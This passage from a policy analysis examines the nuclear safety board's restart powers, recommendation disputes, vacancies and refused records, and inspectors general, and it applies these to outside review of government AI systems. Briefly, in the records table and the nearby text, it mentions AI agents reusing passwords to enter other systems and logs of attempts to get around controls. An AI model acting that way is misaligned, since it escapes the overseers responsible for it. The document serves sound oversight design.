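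The law gave the board authority over restarts but no power to stop a building that was already running. It applied to one plant and to the response to three recommendations, so it was much narrower than the power in Dicks's bill. Under the ordinary procedure, work can continue while the board and the Secretary disagree, but at Rocky Flats the building stayed closed. Section 3133 did not let the Secretary or the President override the board.

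Building 559, a chemistry laboratory, was due to reopen first. The department reviewed the building's readiness too early, before staff had corrected known safety problems. In September 1991 the board recommended that the department complete the review only after these problems were fixed or nearly fixed. The department finished a follow-up review in January 1992, the board found it adequate, and the department authorised the restart. The law probably gave the department a good reason to do the second review properly, but the board had asked for that review more than two months before the law existed.

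The board was still using the power five years later. In a letter of 26 November 1996, it cleared a process for stabilising plutonium solutions in tanks and pipes in Building 371, after its staff had done their own reviews and it had examined the department's. By then the work was meant to make old material safer, but it still needed the board's permission because the law covered all plutonium operations. A restart rule for AI could cause a similar problem if it also prevented engineers from running a halted model in isolation to find the fault.

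Rocky Flats was not a hard test of binding power. Weapons production in the complex ended in 1992, so the board never had to keep a building closed for long while the military urgently needed new warheads.

### What happened to the recommendations

The board issued 45 recommendations by the end of 2002. Energy secretaries accepted every recommendation they received in the board's first two decades, according to Offenhauer. The first rejection came in 2019, according to *In Troubling Move, DOE for First Time Rejects Safety Board Recommendation* (2019), by the campaign group SRS Watch.

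That is an impressive record for a body that can only advise, but accepting a recommendation is easier than carrying it out. For example, the board issued three recommendations about waste at Hanford, all of which formally count as successes. The first, in March 1990, asked the department to monitor waste tanks for conditions that might lead to an explosion. The department's plan arrived in August, but the board found that it did not reflect the urgency of the situation and issued a more detailed recommendation in October. The board issued the third in July 1993, after the department's own auditors found serious weaknesses in how Hanford sampled and analysed the waste.

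The 2019 refusal concerned the buildings at Savannah River that process and store tritium. DNFSB's *Recommendation 2019-02* (2019) warned that a large fire, an explosion or a dropped crane load there could cause radiation sickness or death in a significant number of people. Tritium gas does little harm when inhaled because the body does not retain it, but when it burns it becomes radioactive water vapour, which gives a dose 15,000 to 20,000 times higher. Hundreds of people worked nearby, and a training building with a cafeteria stood about 300 metres away.

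The department's own safety documents rated several of these accidents as "unlikely", which it defines as an annual probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. Over 50 years, that amounts to a probability between 0.5 percent and about 40 percent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). This range is too wide to show how urgent the problem was, but the upper end would be alarming for an accident that could kill many people.

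The board asked for quick measures, such as keeping less tritium in the buildings or fewer people near them. It also asked for permanent controls and a check on whether the site and local hospitals could cope with a large release.

The Department of Energy rejected the whole recommendation. It argued in its *Report on the Secretary of Energy's Final Decision and Supporting Reasoning* that the facilities already provided adequate protection and that further measures would duplicate work under way. It had reduced the permitted amounts of tritium, was finishing a new safety analysis and planned a new building that could withstand earthquakes. It also said that the high dose estimates came from deliberately pessimistic calculations, which assumed that all the facilities would release all their tritium within 20 minutes and that nobody would take protective action. Even under those assumptions,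 the estimated dose to the public outside the site stayed below the department's guideline.

That last point did not answer the board's main concern, the workers on the site. In its reaffirmation, the board acknowledged the department's plans but said they would not fully address the danger to workers, either soon or in the long term. *DOE Report to Congress Steers Clear of DNFSB Battle* (Leone, 2020) reported that the board feared the department had refused because most of the potential victims were its own employees and contractors. The department denied that the board's jurisdiction had influenced the decision. By January 2021, the board's statutory mission expressly included the health and safety of employees and contractors.

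The board also had reason to doubt the department's promises. The board had been raising similar concerns since 1992. The department had made improvements in response, but by 1999 it had downgraded them or they had proved ineffective. It then made new improvements, which it had downgraded by 2011.

The formal exchange took almost seven months. The board issued the recommendation on 11 June 2019, and the department asked for another 45 days to reply, according to the DNFSB timeline. The department refused on 10 September, and the board reaffirmed its position on 5 December. On 3 January 2020, Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, sent the final refusal on the Secretary's behalf. The Department of Energy (2020) published its reasons on 11 June 2020.

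The trade publication Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor pointed out that Congress could not force the department to accept the recommendation. Congress could have passed a law like the one for Rocky Flats, but that would have required a majority in both houses and probably the President's signature. The board could close the recommendation and issue a new one, but that would start the same procedure again.

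### Publicity and binding power

The board's history partly supports Salgado's view that publicity can make advice effective. Energy secretaries accepted its recommendations for decades, after ignoring many earlier panels. A federal appeals court in Washington held that the board was not "strictly advisory", because it had full investigative powers and forced public decisions about health and safety. Even the 2019 refusal came with a signed explanation, which earlier secretaries had not had to provide and which outsiders could compare with the board's evidence.

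At Savannah River's K-reactor, the board questioned the department's experts in public about each outstanding safety issue. Its members, staff and consultants spent more than 300 hours watching the operators. Herbert Kouts, a board member, recalled that staff at the reactor had at first asked, "Why are you people bothering us?", but he later saw a real change in their attitude. In December 1991 the department authorised a restart at 30 percent of the reactor's historical full power, a level the board considered acceptable. The reactor's last run was a brief one in 1992.

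But the board's early success had other causes. James Watkins, who became energy secretary in 1989, had helped lead the navy's nuclear submarine programme and was already making safety a priority. Public attention was also unusually high. In the last three months of Reagan's presidency, the New York Times ran 85 articles about the weapons complex, 39 of them on the front page. House Armed Services panels held 15 hearings on the complex's safety in 1989, but congressional interest fell sharply after 1992. Publicity works only if people pay attention, which the law could not guarantee.

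The board may have avoided recommendations that would have stopped important work, because its members knew the Secretary could refuse and they had to consider cost. That could also help explain the high acceptance rate. Findings by the board's staff contributed to the 2013 pause at Los Alamos, but the laboratory director ordered it only after a call from Washington.

Several official reviewers thought the board needed more power or should be replaced by another regulator. In 1995 a committee appointed by Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary concluded that outside agencies should regulate essentially all safety at the department's nuclear sites. It argued that the department's conflict of interest caused many safety problems, and criticised the board's small size and lack of enforcement powers. In 1996 O'Leary agreed that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission should take over within ten years.

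The change never happened. The next secretary, Federico Peña, began with a trial at three sites, but the government's auditors criticised the choice of sites because none had reactors, weapons plants or heavily contaminated buildings. The board opposed proposals to replace it and consistently said it preferred recommendations to formal regulation. Its experience gives that view some weight, but it was also defending its own existence.

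Binding power would have mattered most in the tritium dispute. The board and the department had exchanged and published their arguments but still disagreed about whether the workers were safe enough. More publicity might have made it politically harder for the department to refuse, but only an outside body with binding power could have taken the decision away from it. That body might have been wrong, since the department had technical arguments and was already building a replacement for part of the site. Limiting the body's power to temporary measures, such as keeping fewer people nearby, would have made such a mistake less serious.

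Publicity is likely to work less well for AI on classified networks, where Glenn's objection applies fully because the public would see neither the evidence nor the Secretary's reply. A restart law like the one for Rocky Flats does not depend on public attention, since the system stays off until the reviewer is satisfied. Its drafters would have to decide what the permission covers. A building is largely the same after a repair, but a supplier's update can change how a model behaves, so permission to run one version should not automatically extend to the next.

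## How a safety reviewer loses its members and its access to information

Since January 2025 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has had too few members to act formally, and in 2026 the Energy Department began refusing its staff access to documents and meetings that had been open to them for years. Neither change needed a vote in Congress. The law that created the board is still in force, and Congress had strengthened the board's right to information in 2019.

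### From five members to one

The board last had all five members in 2017, according to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a review by GAO, Congress's auditor. By 2019 it had three, the minimum for a quorum. It first lost its quorum in October 2023, when a member resigned, and regained it in July 2024, after the Senate confirmed Patricia Lee, a former executive at the Savannah River laboratory.

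The second loss of quorum began on 31 January 2025, after chair Joyce Connery retired, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). That left only Lee and Thomas Summers, and Summers's term ended on 18 October. Lee was still the only member in July 2026, and her term ends in October 2027.

Summers could probably have stayed under the old rules. The earlier law, as DNFSB reproduces it, let members serve past the end of their terms until a successor took office. Congress changed this in 2019, after outside assessors had found the members bitterly divided and the staff demoralised. Board officials told GAO that the change was meant to ensure turnover among members who did not cooperate. Members may now stay on only to preserve a quorum. The board had two members, too few for a quorum, so Summers had to leave.

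The terms also make vacancies worse, because each five-year term starts when the previous one expires, even if the seat is empty. Summers and Lee both told GAO that their nomination and confirmation had taken more than a year, and Lee was sworn in almost two years into the term. If every seat stayed empty for two years out of five, the board would have three members on average, the minimum for a quorum.

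The White House has been slow to fill the seats. President Biden nominated William White in May 2024, according to the Department of Energy's *William "Ike" White Nominated by the President* (2024). White never joined the board, and he appears to be the most recent nominee. The board later sent the White House a list of possible candidates, according to Shetty's *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (2025). In October 2025, Summers said that nobody had been nominated but that administration sources had mentioned two people being vetted (Exchange Monitor's *Departing DNFSB acting head cautiously optimistic on watchdog's future* (2025)). A year later, *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026), the Arms Control Association's notice for a November briefing, still criticized the White House for not nominating enough members.

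The administration supported raising the board's budget from $42 million to $45 million for 2026, and the board had 106 staff and was hiring when Summers left. Summers took this as a sign of support. It may have been, but staff cannot issue formal recommendations, however many the board hires.

### What the board can do without a quorum

For a limited time, the chair can exercise the board's powers without a quorum. The U.S. Code requires the chair to consult an eligible fellow member, notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days, and meet further conditions before making a recommendation or opening an investigation. The Alliance for Nuclear Accountability (2025), a coalition of campaign groups, called this a "temporary one-year statutory quorum". If the year began when Connery left, it ended at the end of January 2026. The arrangement may have ended sooner, because Lee had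 no other member to consult after October 2025.

After a year, according to GAO, the board can essentially offer only non-binding advice. The Secretary of Energy can ignore this advice without explaining why, but cannot do so with a formal recommendation. Board officials told GAO that they would be unable to hold hearings, although the statute allows fewer than three members to hold them. The board issued its most recent recommendation, on moving radioactive material around Los Alamos, in January 2024.

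Before leaving, Summers delegated some powers to senior staff. These included the power to issue reporting requirements, according to a letter to Energy Secretary Chris Wright (DNFSB, 2025). Inspectors stayed at five sites, and the staff continued to publish their observations.

The delegation kept the board working, but the vacancies still became an excuse for the department to withhold information. In 2025 department officials assured GAO that the number of members did not affect their daily dealings with the board. By April 2026, according to DNFSB (2026), some career officials were blaming the missing quorum for the department's failure to answer certain requests. Lee replied that the duty to cooperate does not depend on a quorum. GAO's interviewees had partly predicted the problem when they worried that the department would take letters less seriously without a full board behind them.

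### The first dispute over access

The department had tried to limit the board's access before. In May 2018 it issued Order 140.1, which sharply restricted the board's access to contractors, according to Defense Daily's *Federal Safety Board Details Fears of Lost Access at Nuclear Weapons Sites*. At a hearing that August, the board's staff testified that since then they had struggled to get information, including details of a worker's complaint at Los Alamos and documents on safety problems at its plutonium facility. Department officials denied changing their approach to safety, Insurance Journal (2018) reported. New Mexico's two senators asked Congress to block the order, as well as staff cuts and a reorganisation at the board (ProPublica's *New Mexico Senators Speak Out Over Order*).

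Congress responded in the 2019 defence act. It replaced the board's right to "ready access" to facilities, personnel and information with a right to "prompt and unfettered access", regardless of the hazard category the department assigns to a building, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*. If the Secretary denies a written request, the denial must also be in writing. Twice a year, the board must send the congressional defence committees a list of denials, and the Secretary must give them the reason for each.

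The department then replaced its order with 140.1A, but the two agencies read that differently as well. At the direction of Congress, they signed a memorandum of understanding in February 2022 and a supplementary agreement that June, which set out the board's access to meetings, staff and databases. This seemed to work for a while, and the board's July 2025 report to Congress listed no denials of access for the previous six months.

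### The refusals of 2026

The board again had trouble getting information, this time because of delays. In January 2026 Lee (2026) told Congress that the Secretary had not formally denied any requests but that several had gone unanswered. One concerned PULSE, an underground laboratory in Nevada for subcritical experiments, which use plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The board's staff tried for five months to discuss the laboratory's fire protection with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). Meanwhile, NNSA's leaders conditionally approved an exemption from requirements that included automatic fire suppression, although its own experts had concluded that an exemption was not technically justifiable. The board could still comment, but only after the decision it wanted to advise on had been made.

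On 10 March 2026 two senior officials, James McConnell of NNSA and Greg Sosson of the department's clean-up office, sent field office managers a memorandum with new instructions. It barred staff from giving the board draft standards or "executive deliberative information". Staff who thought a request might exceed the board's authority, or who were unsure, had to withhold the information and refer the question to headquarters and its lawyers. The memorandum set no deadline for an answer. It also overrode the department's existing orders on dealing with the board until the department could rewrite them.

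The next day NNSA paused its support for a review at Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and take apart nuclear weapons. The board's staff were examining the electrical testers used in that work. A faulty tester could send stray electricity into a nuclear explosive, and the plant also relies on the testers to confirm that certain safety components work. The staff had asked for 33 documents and had met NNSA twice. NNSA said it needed to consider whether the review fell within the board's jurisdiction. Four months later NNSA had not announced a conclusion, and the board told Congress it had been unable to do the review.

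Lee wrote to Wright on 29 April, listing 12 unresolved staff requests and asking for a reply within 30 days. Lee had received no reply by 10 July, when DNFSB (2026) reported to Congress that its problems getting access were the most significant in its history. The department had explicitly denied eight requests in six months: three for access to meetings, two for regular reports, two for schedules and one for a set of technical reviews.

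| What the board asked for | The department's response |
|---|---|
| To listen to NNSA's safety and operations calls with its sites | Only for NNSA and its contractors |
| Regular safety and operations reports from the Nevada field office | Supplied with "non-DNF" (not defence nuclear facility) passages blacked out |
| Nevada's schedule of work on safety documents | Supplied with similar passages blacked out |
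| Weekly highlights from Y-12, a weapons plant in Tennessee | "Deliberative or pre-decisional" |
| To observe meetings that set priorities for infrastructure upgrades | Pre-decisional, and largely about other kinds of facility |
| Technical reviews behind two permanent safety exemptions at Pantex | For internal purposes only |
| To observe planning meetings for subcritical experiments | Not invited, after an "internal review" |
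| Schedules of those experiments | Beyond the board's mission |

A day after Lee's April letter, Sosson (2026) noted in *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* that the department typically gives the board more than 3,000 documents a year. Eight refusals are few by comparison, and NNSA did send the slides from its safety calls. But many of the refused items concerned plans and exemptions, on which advice is most useful before officials decide.

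The board also reported 17 "constructive denials", its term for requests and reporting requirements so overdue, with no explanation, that it treats the silence as a refusal. Later events had made two of them moot, and the board included those for completeness, but others were still important. The department had not submitted its annual report on preventing accidental chain reactions, the hazard behind the 2013 pause at Los Alamos. It had also not submitted a progress report on the Savannah River tritium buildings, a report the board had required because the department rejected its 2019 recommendation. The department had finished an internal study of plutonium pit production, the making of warhead cores, but had neither handed it over nor refused to.

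Without this category, an operator could avoid having a refusal on record by never answering. The January report shows an example, in which the department could truthfully say it had denied nothing. The category's weakness is that the board decides for itself when a delay has lasted long enough. A statutory deadline, after which silence counts as a refusal, would remove that discretion.

### Who decides what the board may see

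McConnell and Sosson based the department's case on the limits that Congress wrote into the board's law. The law lets the board oversee only "defense nuclear facilities", which excludes naval reactors, the transport of nuclear explosives and any facility that does no atomic defence work. It also excludes functions relating to the safety of atomic weapons. They argued that the board may review only standards already in force, and that the department must protect the President's and the Secretary's privilege over internal deliberations. They also noted that the law allows the department to deny some requests, and that field offices had complained that board staff asked for more than they were entitled to.

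This reflects a reasonable concern that a reviewer with sole power to set the limits of its authority may keep expanding them. Officials who expect an outside body to read their documents may also write less frankly about unfinished plans.

In the April letter, the board argued that it decides what access it needs, because the Secretary must give it "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever "the Board considers necessary". The Secretary may deny access only to a particular person who lacks a security clearance or does not need the information for their duties. The sentence after the weapons exclusion entitles the board to any weapons information it needs for its work. The board also argued that it may receive drafts, because Congress had forbidden it to publish deliberative information, and that rule would have little purpose if the board could not receive any. The department had accepted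 the board's right to deliberative information in Order 140.1A and in the 2022 memorandum of understanding. After the 2018 dispute, GAO had concluded that the law did not keep such information from the board even before the amendment.

The board has the stronger case on drafts and weapons information, because Congress dealt with both directly. The department has a better case when a request concerns only a building that is not a defence nuclear facility, though a report on a whole site may contain facts that matter to the buildings the board does oversee. Executive privilege is harder to judge, since a court might hold that a statute cannot fully override it. But privilege is a weak reason for withholding the Y-12 highlights and the Nevada schedules, because they were routine working papers that the board had received for years.

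The dispute does not appear to have reached a court. The board's acting general counsel sent the legal objections to the department's lawyers on 18 March and asked for a meeting, but had no reply six weeks later. The department did not immediately comment when the trade press asked about the July report (Exchange Monitor's *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog* (2026)). In late November, Neugeboren's *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (2026) reported that the board still lacked full access to the Nevada site. The defence bill that the House debated in July would authorise up to $45 million for the board (Exchange Monitor's *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached*). That money would pay for staff, but it would not supply the members and information the board lacks.

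### The records an AI reviewer would need

A body reviewing a government-run AI system would depend even more on the operator's records, and the reasons the department gave in 2026 would apply to most of those records with little change.

| Record | What it would tell the reviewer | How an operator could withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Training logs | What data and instructions shaped the model, and what went wrong during training | "Outside jurisdiction", because the model is not yet in use |
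| Incident logs | Errors, near misses and attempts to get around controls | Black out entries about systems the reviewer does not oversee |
| Evaluation results | What the model can do and how often it fails | "Pre-decisional", until an official accepts the risk |
| Access to the model | Whether the operator's test results hold up | "Outside jurisdiction", because it runs on a supplier's or a classified network |
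| Planned changes | What the next version will do differently | "Pre-decisional", until the change goes live |

The "pre-decisional" label does the most damage to a reviewer of AI. Suppose a reviewer had asked the benefits agency in February for the supplier's tests of the March update. The agency could have withheld them as drafts, and by the time that label no longer applied, the new model would have been freezing payments. There is some time to reconsider an exemption for a laboratory that takes years to build, but an AI update may take effect overnight.

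Blacked-out passages would be a particular problem when reviewing AI agents, because agents can move between systems. If an agent used a password from one system to enter another, the first system's log might show only a normal login. The evidence would be in the second system's log, which the reviewer might not be allowed to read.

A law can reduce disputes over jurisdiction by defining the reviewer's remit to cover a model and its copies. The nuclear board's remit depends on the type of facility, which works fairly well for a building that handles plutonium. But within a few weeks, a model can be trained in an open research laboratory, tested in a company's data centre and used on a classified network. If the remit covered only one of those places, the operator could move the work outside it.

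The reviewer would also have to run its own tests on the model. The operator's evaluation results cover only the questions the operator chose, and an operator with a deadline has little reason to choose questions that might reveal problems.

### Remedies for vacancies and refusals

Congress could keep a board's seats filled by naming substitutes in advance. If a seat stayed empty for 90 days, for example, a senior member of the board's technical staff could take it until the Senate confirmed someone. This would have restored the nuclear board's quorum in the spring of 2025. But a president could challenge the arrangement as an intrusion on the power to appoint, and a substitute hoping to keep the seat permanently might avoid offending the White House. The White House would also have less reason to nominate anyone.

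Restoring the old rule, under which members stayed until a successor arrived, would be simpler and would have kept Summers on the board. Congress abolished that rule because it could also keep a quarrelsome or ineffective member there for years. Limiting the extra time to perhaps two years would reduce that risk. Starting each term on the day a member takes office would also help, but the terms might then end close together, letting one president replace most of the board at once.

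The most direct way to protect access is to make it the default. The reviewer would have a standing account on the operator's log and document systems, and the operator would have to justify any restriction. NNSA's Nevada office had given the board's staff similar access, then cut them off from its databases in February 2026 without telling them. A useful rule would therefore keep the account open during any dispute over a restriction. Standing accounts also create a security risk, because each one gives intruders another way in and nobody can recall a stolen copy of a powerful model. Reviewers could test the most sensitive models on the operator's premises, but they would then depend on the operator for machines and technical help.

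A court could order an operator to hand over records. No congressional committee did this for the nuclear board in the months after the board's July report. But litigation is slow, as the case against the Dutch SyRI system showed, and judges may hesitate to settle a dispute between two parts of the same executive branch. A ruling against the reviewer could also permanently narrow its remit. A special procedure with a deadline of a few weeks would make lawsuits more useful, though it would give judges little time to understand the technical evidence.

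The most forceful remedy would pause operations whenever the reviewer lacked a quorum. At present a vacancy does the operator no harm and may even be convenient. A pause would give the operator and the White House a strong reason to fill the seats, but it would also let a few senators stop a programme by blocking a nominee. Had such a rule applied to the nuclear weapons sites, it would have halted work there, including clean-up that makes the sites safer, for about 30 of the 37 months between October 2023 and November 2026. In a benefits agency, a long pause could leave claimants waiting for decisions.

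Under current practice, nuclear work can continue while most of the federal employees who supervise it are absent. When funding lapsed in the 2026 fiscal year, the Department of Energy sent most of NNSA's federal employees home for the first time in recent history, while contractors continued nuclear operations, according to DNFSB (2026).

A narrower rule could let an AI operator keep running its current model while its reviewer lacked a quorum or was waiting for overdue records, but forbid it to install a new version, waive a safeguard or restart a halted system. Under this rule, NNSA could not have approved the PULSE exemption until it had answered the board's staff. The rule would need an exception for urgent repairs, which an operator might stretch to cover ordinary updates. It would also need a limit on how long requests could delay a change, or a reviewer could block one indefinitely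 by asking for more documents.

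## Inspectors general: investigation without command

An inspector general works inside the agency under review and usually has better access to its records than the nuclear safety board has had. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) counts 70 inspectors general, including those at the Departments of Veterans Affairs, Energy and Defense, the National Security Agency and the CIA. They can investigate most AI systems their agencies run, but they cannot order an agency to switch one off. The President can dismiss half of them, including those who oversee whole cabinet departments, for any reason.

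### Powers inside the agency

Most of the rules for inspectors general come from the *Inspector General Act of 1978*. The Senate committee behind the Act saw a conflict of interest in having auditors work for the people whose programmes they audited. An inspector general therefore answers only to the agency head or the official next in rank. Neither may stop an audit, an investigation or a subpoena, according to the copy of the statute in FedLexGraph's *Inspectors General*.

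Inspectors general also summarize their work for Congress twice a year. The agency head must forward each summary within 30 days and may add comments but not change the text. Inspectors general send any recommendation for corrective action to both the agency head and the responsible congressional committees, according to the official text from GovInfo. Most must also post these recommendations online within three days.

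Inspectors general have direct access to their agency's records, can interview people under oath and can subpoena documents and data. The Act requires them to use other means to get documents from federal agencies, so they use subpoenas mainly to get records from outsiders. In the benefits example, the inspector general could ask the agency for its caseworkers' notes and subpoena the supplier's tests of the March update.

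An inspector general who finds "particularly serious or flagrant" problems must report them immediately to the agency head, who has seven calendar days to send the report to Congress unaltered. This "seven-day letter" does not suspend anything, so the fraud model could go on freezing payments. But the agency head would have a week to fix the problem or prepare to explain to Congress why the model was still running.

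### Why an inspector general cannot switch a system off

In 1976 a House committee recommended putting a department's auditors and investigators under one official with "no program operating responsibilities". The 1978 Act kept this principle by allowing an agency head to transfer related functions to the inspector general, but not responsibility for operating a programme.

Halting an AI system is an operating decision. If an inspector general ordered a benefits agency to shut down its fraud model, thousands of claims might be delayed. The inspector general could not then impartially examine whether the shutdown had been worth the delay, and the agency could blame the inspector general for the backlog.

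This is a good reason to keep inspectors general out of routine management, but a weaker reason to deny them a narrow emergency power. A range safety officer, for example, can destroy a rocket without running the launch programme. Under current law, inspectors general can only recommend a halt, but Congress could let them suspend a system for a few days and have someone else review the decision.

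The separation is already under some strain. Since the pandemic, both the Biden and second Trump administrations have involved inspectors general in designing anti-fraud programmes. The Congressional Research Service warns that inspectors general may later have to audit, and perhaps criticise, procedures they helped to design. An inspector general who helped an agency choose its AI monitoring would have the same problem.

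### Investigations that an agency head can block

The rule against interference has exceptions for national security. Section 8 of the 1978 Act puts the Pentagon's inspector general under the direction of the Secretary of Defense when an audit, investigation or subpoena requires information about sensitive operational plans, intelligence or counterintelligence. The same applies to some criminal investigations and to other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The Secretary may forbid the work after deciding it is necessary to do so to preserve national security interests.

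When the Secretary makes such a decision, the inspector general must notify several congressional committees within 30 days, and the Secretary then has another 30 days to give them the reasons. The secretaries of the Treasury and Homeland Security and the Attorney General have similar powers over certain subjects. The Director of National Intelligence and the CIA director can block an investigation to protect "vital national security interests", but must explain the decision to the intelligence committees within seven days.

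For military AI, the exception could cover the systems that most need scrutiny. An audit of Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, would almost certainly require access to operational plans and intelligence, so the Secretary could forbid it. An audit of an AI tool for military payroll would be much harder to block.

Formally blocking an investigation leaves a record in Congress, but nobody has to report anything if an inspector general expects a refusal and chooses an easier subject. Even when an investigation goes ahead, the public may learn little about intelligence agencies' AI, because the law does not expressly require the inspectors general of the CIA and the wider intelligence community to publish their reports. Intelligence staff can raise concerns through separate complaint channels.

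The Act does not give the Secretary of Energy this blocking power, so the department's inspector general can investigate the Genesis Mission more freely. But most inspectors general cover only one agency. If a national laboratory trained a model and the Pentagon used it, two inspectors general could investigate, and the Secretary of Defense could block only the Pentagon's. Congress has sometimes created special inspectors general who could follow a programme across agencies, as it did for the reconstruction of Afghanistan, but none is operating now.

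A military audit would also depend on whether the Pentagon's own AI oversight staff had kept useful records. The office that has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

### From a complaint to a change in the agency

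An inspector general may start work because of a complaint, a legal requirement, a request from Congress or a concern of their own. Agency employees can complain in confidence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general runs a hotline for reports of fraud and of danger to public health and safety. The office does not try to identify anonymous callers, according to NRC OIG's *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025).

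The office then decides whether to open an investigation, an audit or an inspection. An investigation usually concerns misconduct by a particular person and can lead to prosecution or dismissal. An audit or inspection examines a programme. If the caseworker in the benefits example called the hotline, an inspection would probably fit best, because the fault lies in the model and may have arisen without anyone breaking a rule.

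*Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), by the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) Office of Inspector General, covers two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which staff were using to draft medical notes and summarise patients' care. The office lists the review as mandated by Congress, so it could begin without a complaint.

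| Step | Date | Days since the start |
|---|---|---|
| Review opens | 14 October 2025 | 0 |
| Draft of an early warning goes to VA's health administration | 5 January 2026 | 83 |
| Early warning published | 15 January 2026 | 93 |
| Analysis of the evidence finished | 5 February 2026 | 114 |
| Agency replies to the draft report | 19 May 2026 | 217 |
| Final report published | 11 June 2026 | 240 |
| Agency's target for completing the changes | April 2027 | About 18 months |

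A government shutdown near the start delayed the team by 24 days, but more than half of the 240 days came after the team had finished analysing its evidence.

VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a short early-warning memorandum, reported that the health administration had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI. It also reported that the people introducing the tools had not coordinated with the department's patient safety centre. The office sent the memorandum to six congressional committees and subcommittees.

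The inspectors explained in the full report that the stricter rules had not applied to the chat tools because VA had not classed them as high-impact. It had done so for Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts notes, although staff used the chat tools for similar work. Of 135 prompts that staff had shared with one another, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes. VA's AI leaders compared the tools to search engines. The inspectors rejected this comparison because chat tools write new text, which may end up in a patient's record, rather than finding existing pages.

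Nobody knew whether the tools had harmed anyone. VA could not tell which records AI had helped to write. Its safety reporting system receives about 180,000 reports a year, and the inspectors found no mention of AI in it. The tools may have been safe, or staff may have reported incidents by their effect on the patient without noting that AI was involved, a possibility raised by the patient safety centre's AI lead. The report cites a separate study of AI-written clinical notes that found a fabrication rate of 1.5 percent and rated 44 percent of the fabrications as serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them.

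One VA leader told the inspectors that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level", which closely follows the wording of Vought's memorandum. The inspectors replied that the memorandum also requires safeguards in proportion to the risk.

Before the final report appeared, VA gave the patient safety centre a seat on an AI assessment committee and began working with the Defense Health Agency, which shares the reporting system, to add a category for AI. In May, the under secretary for health accepted two of the three recommendations and agreed in principle with the third. The department promised rules on clinical use, testing before deployment and continued monitoring.

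The inspectors did not recommend suspending the tools, which stayed in use throughout. VA reported that it had given Copilot Chat access to web search since the review. All three recommendations were still open when the report came out. The office will check whether the changes work, and the law requires it to list open recommendations in its twice-yearly reports to Congress.

The review could still lead to a halt indirectly. If VA classes the clinical use of the chat tools as high-impact, it must stop that use wherever the required safeguards are missing, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. An inspector general's finding on a classification can bring a system under a binding rule, even though the inspector general cannot order a halt.

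Other audits have found related problems. The Small Business Administration's inspector general called for an AI governance board and better classification of high-impact uses (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*). The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration found that the IRS had inconsistent records of how staff evaluated data quality checks for high-impact models (Bracken, 2026, *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*). The IRS had hundreds of AI uses and had not assessed the risks of some of them (Cohn, 2026, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*).

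At VA's pace, a review of the benefits agency that opened on 1 April would produce an early warning on 3 July and a final report on 27 November. That is too slow to protect the first claimants. The early warning would still arrive before the September deadline for an agency to plan its response to a recommendation under the nuclear board's procedure.

### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, in the first week of President Trump's second term, the White House personnel office dismissed inspectors general across the government. Its two-sentence email cited "changing priorities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. The agencies then cut off the dismissed officials' access to devices, networks and buildings. The Congressional Research Service counts 18 dismissals and CBS News 17. Among cabinet-level agencies, only the inspectors general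 at Justice and Homeland Security kept their jobs, according to *Report Outlines Contributions of Inspectors General Fired by Trump* (Cornett, 2025).

The law required Trump to give both houses of Congress 30 days' written notice with a "substantive rationale" for each dismissal, though he did not need to show neglect of duty or any other specific cause. Congress had strengthened this rule in 2022, after earlier removals under Presidents Obama and Trump. The notice period gives Congress time to object before an inspector general loses access to open cases.

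Trump gave no such notice. He told reporters that "some people thought that some were unfair" or were not doing their jobs, and called the dismissals standard practice. Government Executive (2025) reported that the White House described the inspectors general as "rogue, partisan bureaucrats".

Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued in February 2025, including those from the Pentagon and the Department of Veterans Affairs. On 24 September, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the Inspector General Act (IGA), writing, "President Trump violated the IGA. That much is obvious." But she refused to reinstate them. She found that they had not shown that losing the 30-day notice period caused irreparable harm, and that Trump could have dismissed them again after giving proper notice.

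Reyes postponed the question of back pay until the Supreme Court had decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the President's power to dismiss a federal trade commissioner. The parties returned to court in July 2026, after that decision, and on 20 July Reyes told them to prepare requests for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) and to schedule a conference for late August. Eighteen months after the dismissals, the court had found that Trump broke the law but had not granted the eight any remedy.

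A president who wants to end an investigation can therefore remove the inspector general overnight, and the worst legal consequence may be that the government owes back pay. A new inspector general could continue the case, but would know that they could be removed too.

Replacements have come slowly. By August 2025 Trump had nominated nine, according to the House Oversight Committee Democrats (2025), who objected that some were his supporters. The Congressional Research Service found that vacancies remained high in 2025 and 2026, partly because of the pace of nominations and Senate action. It also cites reports that some offices now have political appointees in management posts below the inspector general, a sharp break with earlier practice.

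When an inspector general's post becomes vacant, a deputy normally takes over automatically. Since 2022, the President can choose a different acting inspector general only from people with recent experience in such an office, and only after notifying Congress. But an acting inspector general who wants the permanent job may avoid offending the agency or the White House. Trump also replaced acting inspectors general at five agencies in 2025, according to Government Executive's *Inspectors general targeted for funding cuts in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026).

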